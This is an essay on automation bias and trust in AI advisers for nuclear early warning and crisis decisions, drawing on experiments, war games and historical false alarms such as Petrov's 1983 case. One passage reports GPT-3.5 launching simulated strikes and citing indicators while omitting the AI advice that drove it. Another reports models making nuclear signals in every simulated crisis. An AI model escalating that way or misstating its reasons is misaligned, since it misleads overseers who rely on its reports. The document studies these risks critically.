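In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), nine military officers, most of whom had flown drones, replied to the survey's findings, mainly by citing what controllers had done in combat. They report that in the battle for the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were close enough to endanger friendly troops, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Such strikes need the ground commander's explicit permission. If trust means willingness to use a drone, these controllers trusted drones in the situation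 where the survey had found the most reluctance.

Anderson and colleagues also criticised the sample. The observers were not qualified to direct strikes, and many of the Marine controllers were aircrew from piloted aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider had found respondents through other respondents, which can produce a sample of friends with similar opinions. The survey ended in early 2015, before much of the fighting against Islamic State, during which drone crews gained experience and a better reputation.

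The combat record does not show that the survey answers were wrong when people gave them. Controllers may have chosen drones for their small missiles and long flight times, and might still have preferred a pilot overhead, all else being equal. Anderson and colleagues themselves argue that controllers choose whichever aircraft suits the target. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepted that the survey had identified real limitations of drones but disagreed that the United States should therefore reconsider its commitment to them.

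The most important objection to applying the survey to nuclear warning is that a drone has a human crew. A controller talks to its pilot by radio, much as with any other aircraft, so the survey measured trust in distant people at least as much as trust in machines. But the distinction between confidence and trust still applies, because an officer could believe that a warning system is accurate and yet not want a decision about nuclear war to depend on it.

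### From aircraft to nuclear warning

These studies count against the assumption that soldiers defer to machines because they are used to obeying orders. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources. However, none of the studies sampled missile-warning crews. In the easier rounds, the cadets could also tell from the picture whether the AI was wrong, while missile-warning crews have no similar check until radar data arrive.

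The harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, were more like the watch team's situation. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their error analysis because participants could not have verified the advice. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers more often when the task was harder, so the cadets' low error rate may not apply to a warning that nobody can yet check.

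The cadets also answered before they heard the AI's answer, and may have been reluctant to abandon their own. In a warning centre, officers usually see the machine's output before they form an opinion. The experiment is closer to decision support, where a leader may already favour a course of action when the software suggests another. The experiment did not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

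The study also did not test people working under orders. Kahn and colleagues note that a military could build over-reliance into its procedures by instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Warning crews follow detailed rules about what counts as confirmation, so a bad rule could lead even well-calibrated officers to report a false attack with high confidence.

There is even less evidence about national leaders. A president may know no more about AI than the civilians in these surveys, and on Bruce Blair's timeline would hear a commander's recommendation without seeing the system's output. The cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an AI. If leaders behave similarly, they would be no more likely to question a machine's mistake when a trusted officer relayed it than when it came directly from the machine.

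A leader who shared the Israeli personnel's reluctance to kill on an AI's recommendation might be slow to accept a nuclear strike that software proposed. That reluctance would offer less protection against a false warning, because a leader who believes that missiles are on the way could order retaliation without feeling that a machine had recommended it.

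## Simulated nuclear crises with an AI adviser

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao describes an experiment that came closer to a nuclear decision than any of these studies. For an undergraduate thesis, Tao put 113 people in roughly the position of Stanislav Petrov in 1983. A computer indicated that a nuclear attack was likely, but the other evidence they had suggested otherwise.

### Five crises with North Korea

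Participants read about five hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. Some indicators were reassuring and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean North Korea had switched to secure channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read the scenario, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

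One group had only the indicators. The other two also read a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear data, though Tao controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one of the groups with an AI, the assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times. In the other, the AI failed once, reporting an unreasonably high risk in a low-risk crisis.

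In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Participants' experience before the fifth crisis | People | Launched in the fifth crisis | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that was right four times | 35 | 11 | 31.4% | 19% to 48% |
| No AI | 34 | 3 | 8.8% | 3% to 23% |
| An AI that was wrong once | 44 | 4 | 9.1% | 4% to 21% |

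Tao's summary gives only the percentages and the total. The numbers of people in the table are the only whole numbers that fit both, and the confidence intervals follow from those numbers.

The launch rate was 23 percentage points higher among people with the reliable AI than among people without AI. The 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 40 points, so the effect could be slight or very large. Tao describes it as a more than threefold increase, but there were only three launches in the group without AI, and the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 12. On Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the eleven people who launched with the reliable AI had not done so, that figure would have been 6%.

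The participants' risk estimates make chance a less likely explanation. As a group, the people who had found the AI reliable gave significantly higher estimates after seeing its figure of 67%.

### Did they trust it too much?

Tao measured automation bias as the difference in launch rates between people with the reliable AI and those with no AI. This difference measures how much the advice influenced people, and some of that influence may have been justified. After four successes in a row, someone who had initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely should have expected the AI to be right about 83% of the time.

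On the other hand, the AI's assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could also read. Anyone who read them carefully had good reason to doubt the 67%, but 105 seconds allows only about four seconds per indicator, with no time left for the two decisions. Some participants may have relied on the AI because they had not finished reading. Skitka's students likewise seemed to follow wrong instructions mainly because they did not check the gauges.

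Believing the AI was also not enough to justify a launch. Striking at a 67% chance of attack makes sense, by the formula for p*, only if an unnecessary nuclear strike is less than about twice as bad as failing to pre-empt a real one. Most participants with the reliable AI did not launch.

Tao found that people tended to launch once their estimate of the risk passed about 61%. A participant who thought the indicators alone implied a 20% chance of attack would have had to give the AI's figure a weight of 87%, on the measure that Logg and colleagues used, to reach that threshold. In Logg's experiments, people gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 34% to 45%. The eleven who launched therefore probably accepted the AI's figure almost entirely, unless they already thought the risk was high or were more willing than most to launch. Others could have moved their estimates much closer to the AI's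 figure without reaching 61%, so the launch rate probably understates how many people the AI influenced.

The task was also closer to decision support than to early warning. The AI was predicting what North Korea would do, with no missiles in the air. Horowitz and colleagues warned that such predictions are not based on real data. Tao's participants found out within minutes whether each prediction had come true, but an official using such software would normally learn only that no attack had come yet.

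### The missing human adviser

No participant in the experiment received the same warning from a person. Tao acknowledges that a credible human assessment might have swayed participants just as much, in which case "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the effect. Earlier results make this a serious possibility. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, and the public in the nine-country survey had no consistent preference between them.

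Tao's experiment could easily have compared AI with human advice by adding a group that read the same 67% assessment under a human analyst's name. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) made this comparison for a decision about charity. It asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would donate, and randomly assigned them to discuss the choice with a language model, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to donate.

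If that group had also launched about 31% of the time, a false warning from an AI would be just as dangerous, but the cause would be a general readiness to believe a confident adviser. Teaching officers about the particular weaknesses of AI would then address only part of the problem.

### Would sceptics have believed a true warning?

People who had seen the AI fail launched about as often as people who had no AI (p = 0.967), and the AI's figure of 67% did not significantly raise their estimates of the risk. Tao concludes that the earlier failure "inoculated" them against automation bias and proposes training operators with simulated failures.

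The groups are too small to show that the protection was complete. The difference between their launch rates was close to zero, but the 95% interval runs from about 15 percentage points lower to 14 higher, so the AI could still have substantially influenced people who had seen it fail.

A more basic problem is that the fifth crisis contained a false warning, so anyone who ignored the AI would have done well. Tao's participants may have learned to examine its output more critically, as Tao suggests, or they may have stopped listening to it. An adviser that has been right three times out of four usually deserves some weight, but in Dietvorst's experiments, people who saw a model make mistakes often abandoned it even though it was still better than they were.

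To separate these explanations, some participants would have to face a last crisis in which the indicators were ambiguous, the AI reported a high risk and North Korea really was about to attack. If people who had seen the earlier failure raised their risk estimates for true warnings but not for false ones, the failure would have improved their judgment. If they ignored both, it would have replaced automation bias with a trust gap. Risk estimates would be a better measure than decisions to strike first, because a person can believe a true warning and still have good reasons not to strike.

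The AI also made the same kind of error both times, giving a high figure in a mild crisis, so the earlier failure might not have prepared anyone for an AI that wrongly reports calm. Tao did not test that error, although Skitka's results suggest that errors may be harder to catch when a system is silent or reassuring.

### Who took part

About 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Another 7%, or about eight people, reported knowledge of nuclear security, and 9% had some military affiliation. The participants with relevant backgrounds were spread over three groups, which left far too few in each to show whether experts behaved differently.

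Tao gives reasons to expect either more or less automation bias in a real crisis. If people follow a machine to save effort, those facing a real nuclear war would probably make the effort. Senior decision-makers may also be more sceptical of AI than the public, or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under more stress, they would have far too much data to read in full, and they might have seen the system work well for months or years instead of four times in a few minutes.

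Tao also ran the survey on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. With a reliable AI adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four, while neither launched without an adviser. Both models are obsolete, so these rates are only of historical interest. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its justification cited the indicators but not the AI's advice. Anyone planning to use one model to check another's warnings should test whether newer models do the same.

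### Experts around a table

Two exercises with more expert players produced different results. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier one, in which players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. The US State Department sponsored the exercise, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran it. AI's role grew each round, from limited uses to merging streams of data, then supporting decisions, and finally helping to choose targets.

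The players discounted the AI tools' output and expressed more confidence in human sources. Wehsener and colleagues give no figures for this difference and recommend further study of its size. Some players said that decision-makers learn how much to doubt human intelligence but have no comparable sense of how much to doubt an algorithm. They also feared that an enemy might have corrupted the data. Several warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. If so, the players' preference for human sources was partly a trust gap.

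The players' willingness to use AI depended on its purpose. They largely accepted an algorithm for reducing casualties, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Some would let the systems run during a crisis to see how well they performed, but would not use them.

These players were more sceptical than Tao's participants, perhaps because they had less reason to trust the tools. They complained that they lacked full accuracy statistics, whereas a third of Tao's participants had just watched an AI get four crises right. AI researchers also took part and asked technical questions, and Wehsener and colleagues think decision-makers with little technical background would probably have reached very different results. The players could also discuss their doubts at length, and some might have followed the same tools if they had been alone with a deadline.

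### Trusting the AI when it agrees

The European Leadership Network, a London-based policy organisation, held the more recent exercise. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on this workshop for younger members of the network and other specialists. The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked in groups with a "digital twin", an early prototype of a computer simulation of a nuclear crisis.

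Each group went through the same crisis three times. In the first round, they had diplomatic options and intelligence updates, and they discussed the crisis among themselves. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI-based warnings that pointed out where bias might enter a decision, without recommending what to do. The simulation also included a decision-support tool that showed threat warnings and predictions, often with graphs or confidence intervals.

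Pogrebna and Paul observed that participants accepted the AI's output when it supported what they already thought and tended to dismiss it when it did not. One participant said of the output, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Few groups identified moments when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Participants also thought that people who were unsure of themselves might rely too heavily on the AI.

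A calculation shows why selective trust is dangerous. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that an enemy is preparing to attack and consults an AI that is right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. By Bayes' theorem, the official's estimate should rise to 86% if the AI reports preparations and fall to 27% if it reports none. If the initial 60% estimate is right, the AI will report preparations 56% of the time, so the revised estimate should still average 60%.

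Suppose the official accepts the AI's report when it agrees with their view but ignores it when it disagrees. The estimate rises to 86% in the first case and stays at 60% in the second, for an average of 74%. On average, consulting the AI has made the official more confident of an attack without good reason. An official who initially believed there was no danger would become overconfident in the same way. Workshop participants also recognised this second risk, and one suggested that leaders might be tempted into riskier strategies if the predicted probability of conflict was low.

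Some selective trust is sensible. A report that contradicts strong evidence is a reason to suspect that the adviser has failed, just as a lone alarm on a calm day is a reason to suspect the sensor. The official in the example is wrong to give contrary reports no weight regardless of the AI's record.

Tao's results seem to contradict this observation, because the AI in the fifth crisis disagreed with the visible evidence and about a third of the people who had found it reliable launched anyway. How firmly people held their own views may explain the difference. Most of Tao's participants knew little about the subject and saw the AI's figure before they had to commit to an estimate, while the specialists in the workshop had opinions about deterrence and adversaries before they saw any output. Horowitz and Kahn similarly found that people who had done badly during practice were more likely to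 change their answers on an AI's advice. Nobody has tested this explanation in a nuclear scenario.

The workshop is much weaker evidence than Tao's experiment, despite its better-qualified participants. Tao compared separate groups that, apart from chance, differed only in the advice they received. Every group at the workshop played the three rounds in the same order, so by the third round the players had practised the crisis twice and discussed it at length. Any change in their decisions could have come from practice or from the new warnings. Comparing the first two rounds does not isolate the effect of AI advice either, because the second also added deepfakes and cyber disruption.

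Pogrebna and Paul also don't report how many people took part or how many decisions they made. Much of their evidence is participants' reflections, some of which were predictions about how real leaders would behave. The organisers had explicitly invited everyone to look for bias, and people who look for bias often find it. Participants noticed that their groups tended to defer to whoever spoke confidently, so a few speakers could have shaped the reflections as well as the decisions.

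Still, the workshop covered group discussion, which Tao's survey left out. A president would normally hear advice in a conference, where a senior officer might cite an AI's output to support a view the officer already held. Others would find it hard to object once the group had begun to agree.

### War games with officials

A stronger study would combine Tao's controlled comparison with the workshop's experienced players. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for experimental war games, in which researchers simplify the rules and run the same game dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI decision support. In a traditional military game, such as the 1983 American exercise Proud Prophet, players may learn a great deal from one long crisis, but nobody can tell which feature caused the outcome. Rautenbach concedes that much of what people claim to know about AI and nuclear decisions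 rests on theory and historical analogy.

No published war game yet seems to have randomly assigned officials to receive AI advice in a nuclear crisis. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a paper presented to the British International Studies Association in June 2026, argues that decision-support systems may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions and creating an illusion of certainty. Its evidence comes from behavioural theory and from the reported use of such systems to select targets for conventional strikes in Gaza and Ukraine.

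Exercises with officials have mostly put AI in roles other than adviser. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an April 2025 workshop where more than 60 officials, technical experts and others discussed four imagined futures, including one in which countries had agreed on limits for AI in nuclear command and another in which they were racing to adopt it. The participants considered the risk of relying too much on AI-generated intelligence, but they did not have an AI adviser during the exercise. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an Arctic war game from NSI, an institute at George Mason University, NATO defence attachés played against an AI playing Russia. The attachés and outside experts judged whether the AI behaved plausibly.

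CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* shows that experienced people will take part in randomised games. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis simulations for players with at least ten years in national security and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy. A similar game could vary the advice players receive.

### Games played only by language models

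Researchers have studied the advice language models give more than how people respond to it, because the models can play thousands of games at little cost. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons less often than they threatened to, and full-scale nuclear war was rare.

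These tendencies may depend on how researchers set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. The models avoided escalation in the first two versions, and in the third, League and Dawson gave one side an explicit objective. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a prompt, or just running it again, can change a model's decision. A government therefore could not assume that its own AI adviser would behave like the models in a published study.

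An article in War on the Rocks in April 2026 pointed out that war game data are fundamentally human data, since players bring their careers, cultures and unspoken professional beliefs to the game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. But the experts and the models played separately, so the comparison does not show what the experts would have done with a model's advice.

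As with false alarms, the risk from bad advice depends on how often the system gives it and how often people act on it. Games between models can help estimate how often an AI would wrongly recommend a strike, but not how often people would follow that advice.

Estimating how often people would follow such a recommendation would take many more participants than Tao had. If the true launch rates were close to those in the experiment, measuring the difference between them to within five percentage points would take about 450 people in each group. A war game where teams make each decision together would need as many teams in each group. Asking every player for a probability before and after the advice would require fewer people, and would also record how the advice influenced those who decided not to launch. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial, but warns that no current simulation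 captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

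## What operators did in real nuclear false alarms

Since 1960, warning crews have several times actually faced the situation these games simulate, in which a machine indicates an attack when none is under way. Five cases are known well enough to compare. In all five, people decided in time that there was no attack, but they relied on different kinds of evidence, and disbelieving the warning did not always stop the alert.

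| Alarm | What the machines indicated | Main evidence against an attack | Time until people dismissed it | How far the alert spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Dozens of Soviet missiles | The radar had detected the moon | Soon, but no agreed figure | NORAD's highest alert level, by one account |
| NORAD, November 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Six to eight minutes | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
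| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later land-based ones | Sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense | Minutes, but the alert lasted 33 | Bomber crews started engines; a Pacific command aircraft took off |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Five American missiles | Too few missiles for a real attack | Under five minutes for the duty officer | Higher Soviet command posts |
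| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One rocket resembling a submarine missile | Its path led away from Russia | Several minutes | President Yeltsin |

### Displays that the sensors contradicted

On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow reached NORAD's live displays, which showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memoranda, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for President Carter. NORAD's staff unsurprisingly could not tell immediately that the attack was spurious, since a test scenario is meant to look like an attack.

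But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data they received directly from the sensors did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 approaching. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight minutes passed between when the test data appeared and when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way, so the two figures may refer to different decisions.

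It also helped that an attack was unlikely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tensions were low at the time, so some people were sceptical from the beginning. In a crisis, people would have doubted the same display less, even though the sensors would still have contradicted it.

Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts of what the nuclear forces did conflict. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown's account was secret and dates from within two weeks of the event, which makes it more credible, but he also had an interest in reassuring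 the president.

In June 1980 the fault was in the link between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD checked that the lines were open by continuously sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no indication of a launch and no display of what their own system was sending.

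Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving very different numbers. If a faulty chip had sent every post the same plausible, steadily rising number, only the first of these reasons would have remained.

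The alert nevertheless continued. SAC's duty officer had already ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. About twelve minutes after the first alarm, missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display too, and its duty officer convened a display conference. According to NORAD's own chronology, NORAD judged the information false about a minute into that conference. Ten minutes later the Pentagon officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference.

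Hart and Goldwater explain this last step as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference triggers its own precautions, and as one of them, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though officers had already determined that the warning was false. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

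Laboratory experiments on automation bias mostly measure whether people accept a wrong answer. On 3 June the officers rejected the false warning, but their organisations still acted on it because the rules tied certain actions to an indication of attack or to the level of a conference. A survey of the officers' trust in the computer would not have shown this.

Three days later NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, describes the information as almost identical to that in the earlier alarm. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD took about four minutes to declare that there was no threat, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

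Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's first alert prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting their engines commits nobody to an attack. A precaution that does so little harm if the alarm is false needs little evidence. The second alert is harder to defend, because NORAD was trying to reproduce the error at the time. But a commander who ignored the display that afternoon would also have ignored a real attack that arrived during the test.

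The senators accepted that the controllers had handled the erroneous data well, but asked whether they could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. A crew that has just spent half an hour establishing that its screens are wrong has good reason to distrust them, and an enemy able to insert false data could exploit that distrust. The June alarms therefore exposed the system to the risk of distrust as well as over-reliance.

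Precautions can also frighten the other side. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed defence official did not rule this out and hoped the Soviet system had similar safeguards.

### Confidence in the repairs

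After each alarm, officials had to decide how far to trust the repaired system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in November 1979 that new rules for connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible. Four months later NORAD's commander reported, in a letter held by the National Security Archive, that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The popular story that somebody loaded the wrong tape is therefore unconfirmed.

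An official memorandum held by the National Security Archive describes another case, in which an operator's error during a test led the satellite ground station in Australia to transmit test data as real. The test team recognised the mistake. The memorandum also states that the established test procedures preclude any false alert.

The June 1980 alarms had a different cause, so Brown's narrower promise held, but it had covered little of the system as a whole. Brown then warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. When Brown reported that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. It later built one, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*.

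Officials differed over whether people had been a reliable safeguard. Brown thought the episodes showed that human judgment could override computer mistakes. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the outcome could have been worse if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argued that blaming a cheap chip let the defence establishment avoid asking why its system could turn a chip failure into an alert. Brown's evidence supports the narrower claim that officers with direct access to working sensors can recognise a false display.

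People further from the sensors may have been easier to convince that an attack was real. According to a 1996 account by the former defence secretary Robert Gates, a military assistant, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call reporting some 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

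The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this story in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that alarm better. The story is also second-hand. If it is roughly right, Brzezinski, the president's adviser, came to believe in an attack that every command post doubted within minutes, because he heard the number of missiles before he heard that no sensor had detected them.

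### Sensors that had detected something real

Checking the display against the sensors does not help when a sensor has detected a real object and the computer or its operators misidentify it. On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level before officials worked out that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. The National Security Archive says only that people quickly understood the report to be false. In the usual telling, the first strong doubt was political. NORAD's Canadian deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, at the United Nations. That was a reason to think an attack less likely, and seeing it required no knowledge of radar.

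In a false alarm on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) described the alarm to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. (The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) Odom had listened to NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

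The rules called for the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom added that a few weeks earlier another radar had also reported a track with high confidence. That radar had correctly detected an object, but the object was space debris.

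NORAD's statement was about whether the equipment was working, while Odom needed to know whether there was a missile. A working sensor can correctly detect an object that is harmless. An officer who takes "high confidence" to mean the probability of an attack will trust the warning too much, even if nobody has said anything false.

In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched several missiles near the Kuril Islands during routine training. US warning computers calculated that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Records at the National Security Archive show that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft began to taxi. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

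On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Its early flight looked to Russian radar crews like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal through which a Russian president would authorise a launch. Within several minutes, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

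Specialists disagree about how serious the 1995 alarm was. Yeltsin's statement is the best-known evidence that it reached Russia's leadership, and he had political reasons to look alert. A single rocket in peacetime was also weak evidence of an attack. But the crews lacked the letter from Norway, and because the radars had worked correctly, a rule to trust a properly functioning sensor would not have helped them.

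All three of the later cases were resolved with time, when the predicted impact did not occur or the object's path became clear. A policy of launching on warning limits how long leaders can wait for such evidence.

### Petrov's decision

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check than the American ones of 1979 and 1980, because the error began with the satellites. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the satellite system as newly inaugurated. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that shortly after midnight a siren sounded, a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and the computer rated the report "high reliability". The system then reported four more launches, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

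Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a reprint of a technical analysis, says he decided in under five minutes and that the decision was largely a guess. It says sunlight reflected off clouds probably caused the alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the American missile fields and a satellite could line up so that clouds reflected far more light to the satellite than its designers had expected.

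According to Physics Today, Petrov's main reason was that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, and the computer had reported only five. This was sound reasoning, since a report of five missiles is much less likely in a real attack than in a malfunction. But it depended on what Petrov had learned to expect of an attack. Soviet leaders also feared a sudden strike aimed at the leadership, which might begin with few missiles. When the American radar reported a single missile in 1979, the small number did not lead the duty officers to dismiss the report.

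Petrov also doubted the satellites. According to Chatham House, his intuition was guided by his experience that Soviet warning systems were patchy. If they were, his doubt was well calibrated. Horowitz's three-stage model predicts that people will trust a new technology too much, but Petrov, who worked with the system, was already sceptical of it, while its designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment.

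His other reason was that nothing else confirmed the launches. This was weak evidence when Petrov made the call, because ground radars would have detected real missiles only minutes later and so would have shown nothing yet in either case. The lack of radar detections became good evidence only afterwards. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, based on a 2013 interview, he recalled realising after 23 minutes that nothing had happened.

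Petrov later recalled putting the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. An alarm from the satellite in the earlier worked example multiplied the odds of an attack by 990. It would leave an even chance only if the probability of an attack that day had been about one in a thousand before the alarm, or roughly one attack every three years. If the satellite gave false alarms ten times as often, that probability would have to be about one in a hundred. Both figures are high even for 1983, and they leave out the small number of missiles, which made a real attack less likely. If Petrov remembered his estimate correctly, he trusted the computer at least as much as he should have.

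Petrov reported with more confidence than he had. By the earlier reasoning about the harm each error would do, that made sense if he feared a false warning more than a missed attack. But he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about whether he might start a world war, and that "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was" (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

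Petrov's doubt was therefore probably well calibrated. His flat statement that the alarm was false proved right, but it went beyond what he knew. He was lucky that sunlight on clouds registered as only five missiles, because a fault that showed hundreds would have removed his best reason for doubt. It also mattered that he was the one on duty, if he was right that his colleagues, "taught to give and obey orders", would have passed the alarm on. He attributed his independence to a civilian education. That is one man's view of colleagues who never faced the same decision, and in the later West Point experiment cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did.

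### How close the 1983 alarm came to a launch

Horowitz gives the usual reading, that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki. Petrov's job was to monitor data, and he worked several levels below anyone who could order a launch. The alert went automatically to higher command centres, which had procedures for checking it. If they had believed it, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have come after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

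This also undermines the BBC obituary *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, which states that Petrov did not report the missiles to his superiors. Petrov said he telephoned them, and according to Podvig, the computer had already sent them the alarm. Petrov added a human judgment that the alarm was false.

Chatham House takes a middle position, that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain for a launch order. The public evidence supports no stronger version of the claim that Petrov saved the world. Podvig's argument about what Soviet procedure required is convincing, but procedure is a less certain guide to what leaders would have done that autumn if several command posts had confirmed an attack, because some leaders already feared one.

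### RYAN and the measurement of fear

In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told the agency that its "main objective" was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The programme that followed was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the KGB had in effect already concluded that the West was likely to strike first, and it sent its officers to find supporting facts. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers there reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe them.

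RYAN also had a computer model. The main public description is in a review of the war scare by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises American presidents on intelligence. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* dates the review to February 1990. The model compared the two superpowers using some 40,000 items of military, political and economic data, weighted by what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet analysts considered their country safe at 60 percent or above and dangerously inferior below 40 percent. By 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45 percent.

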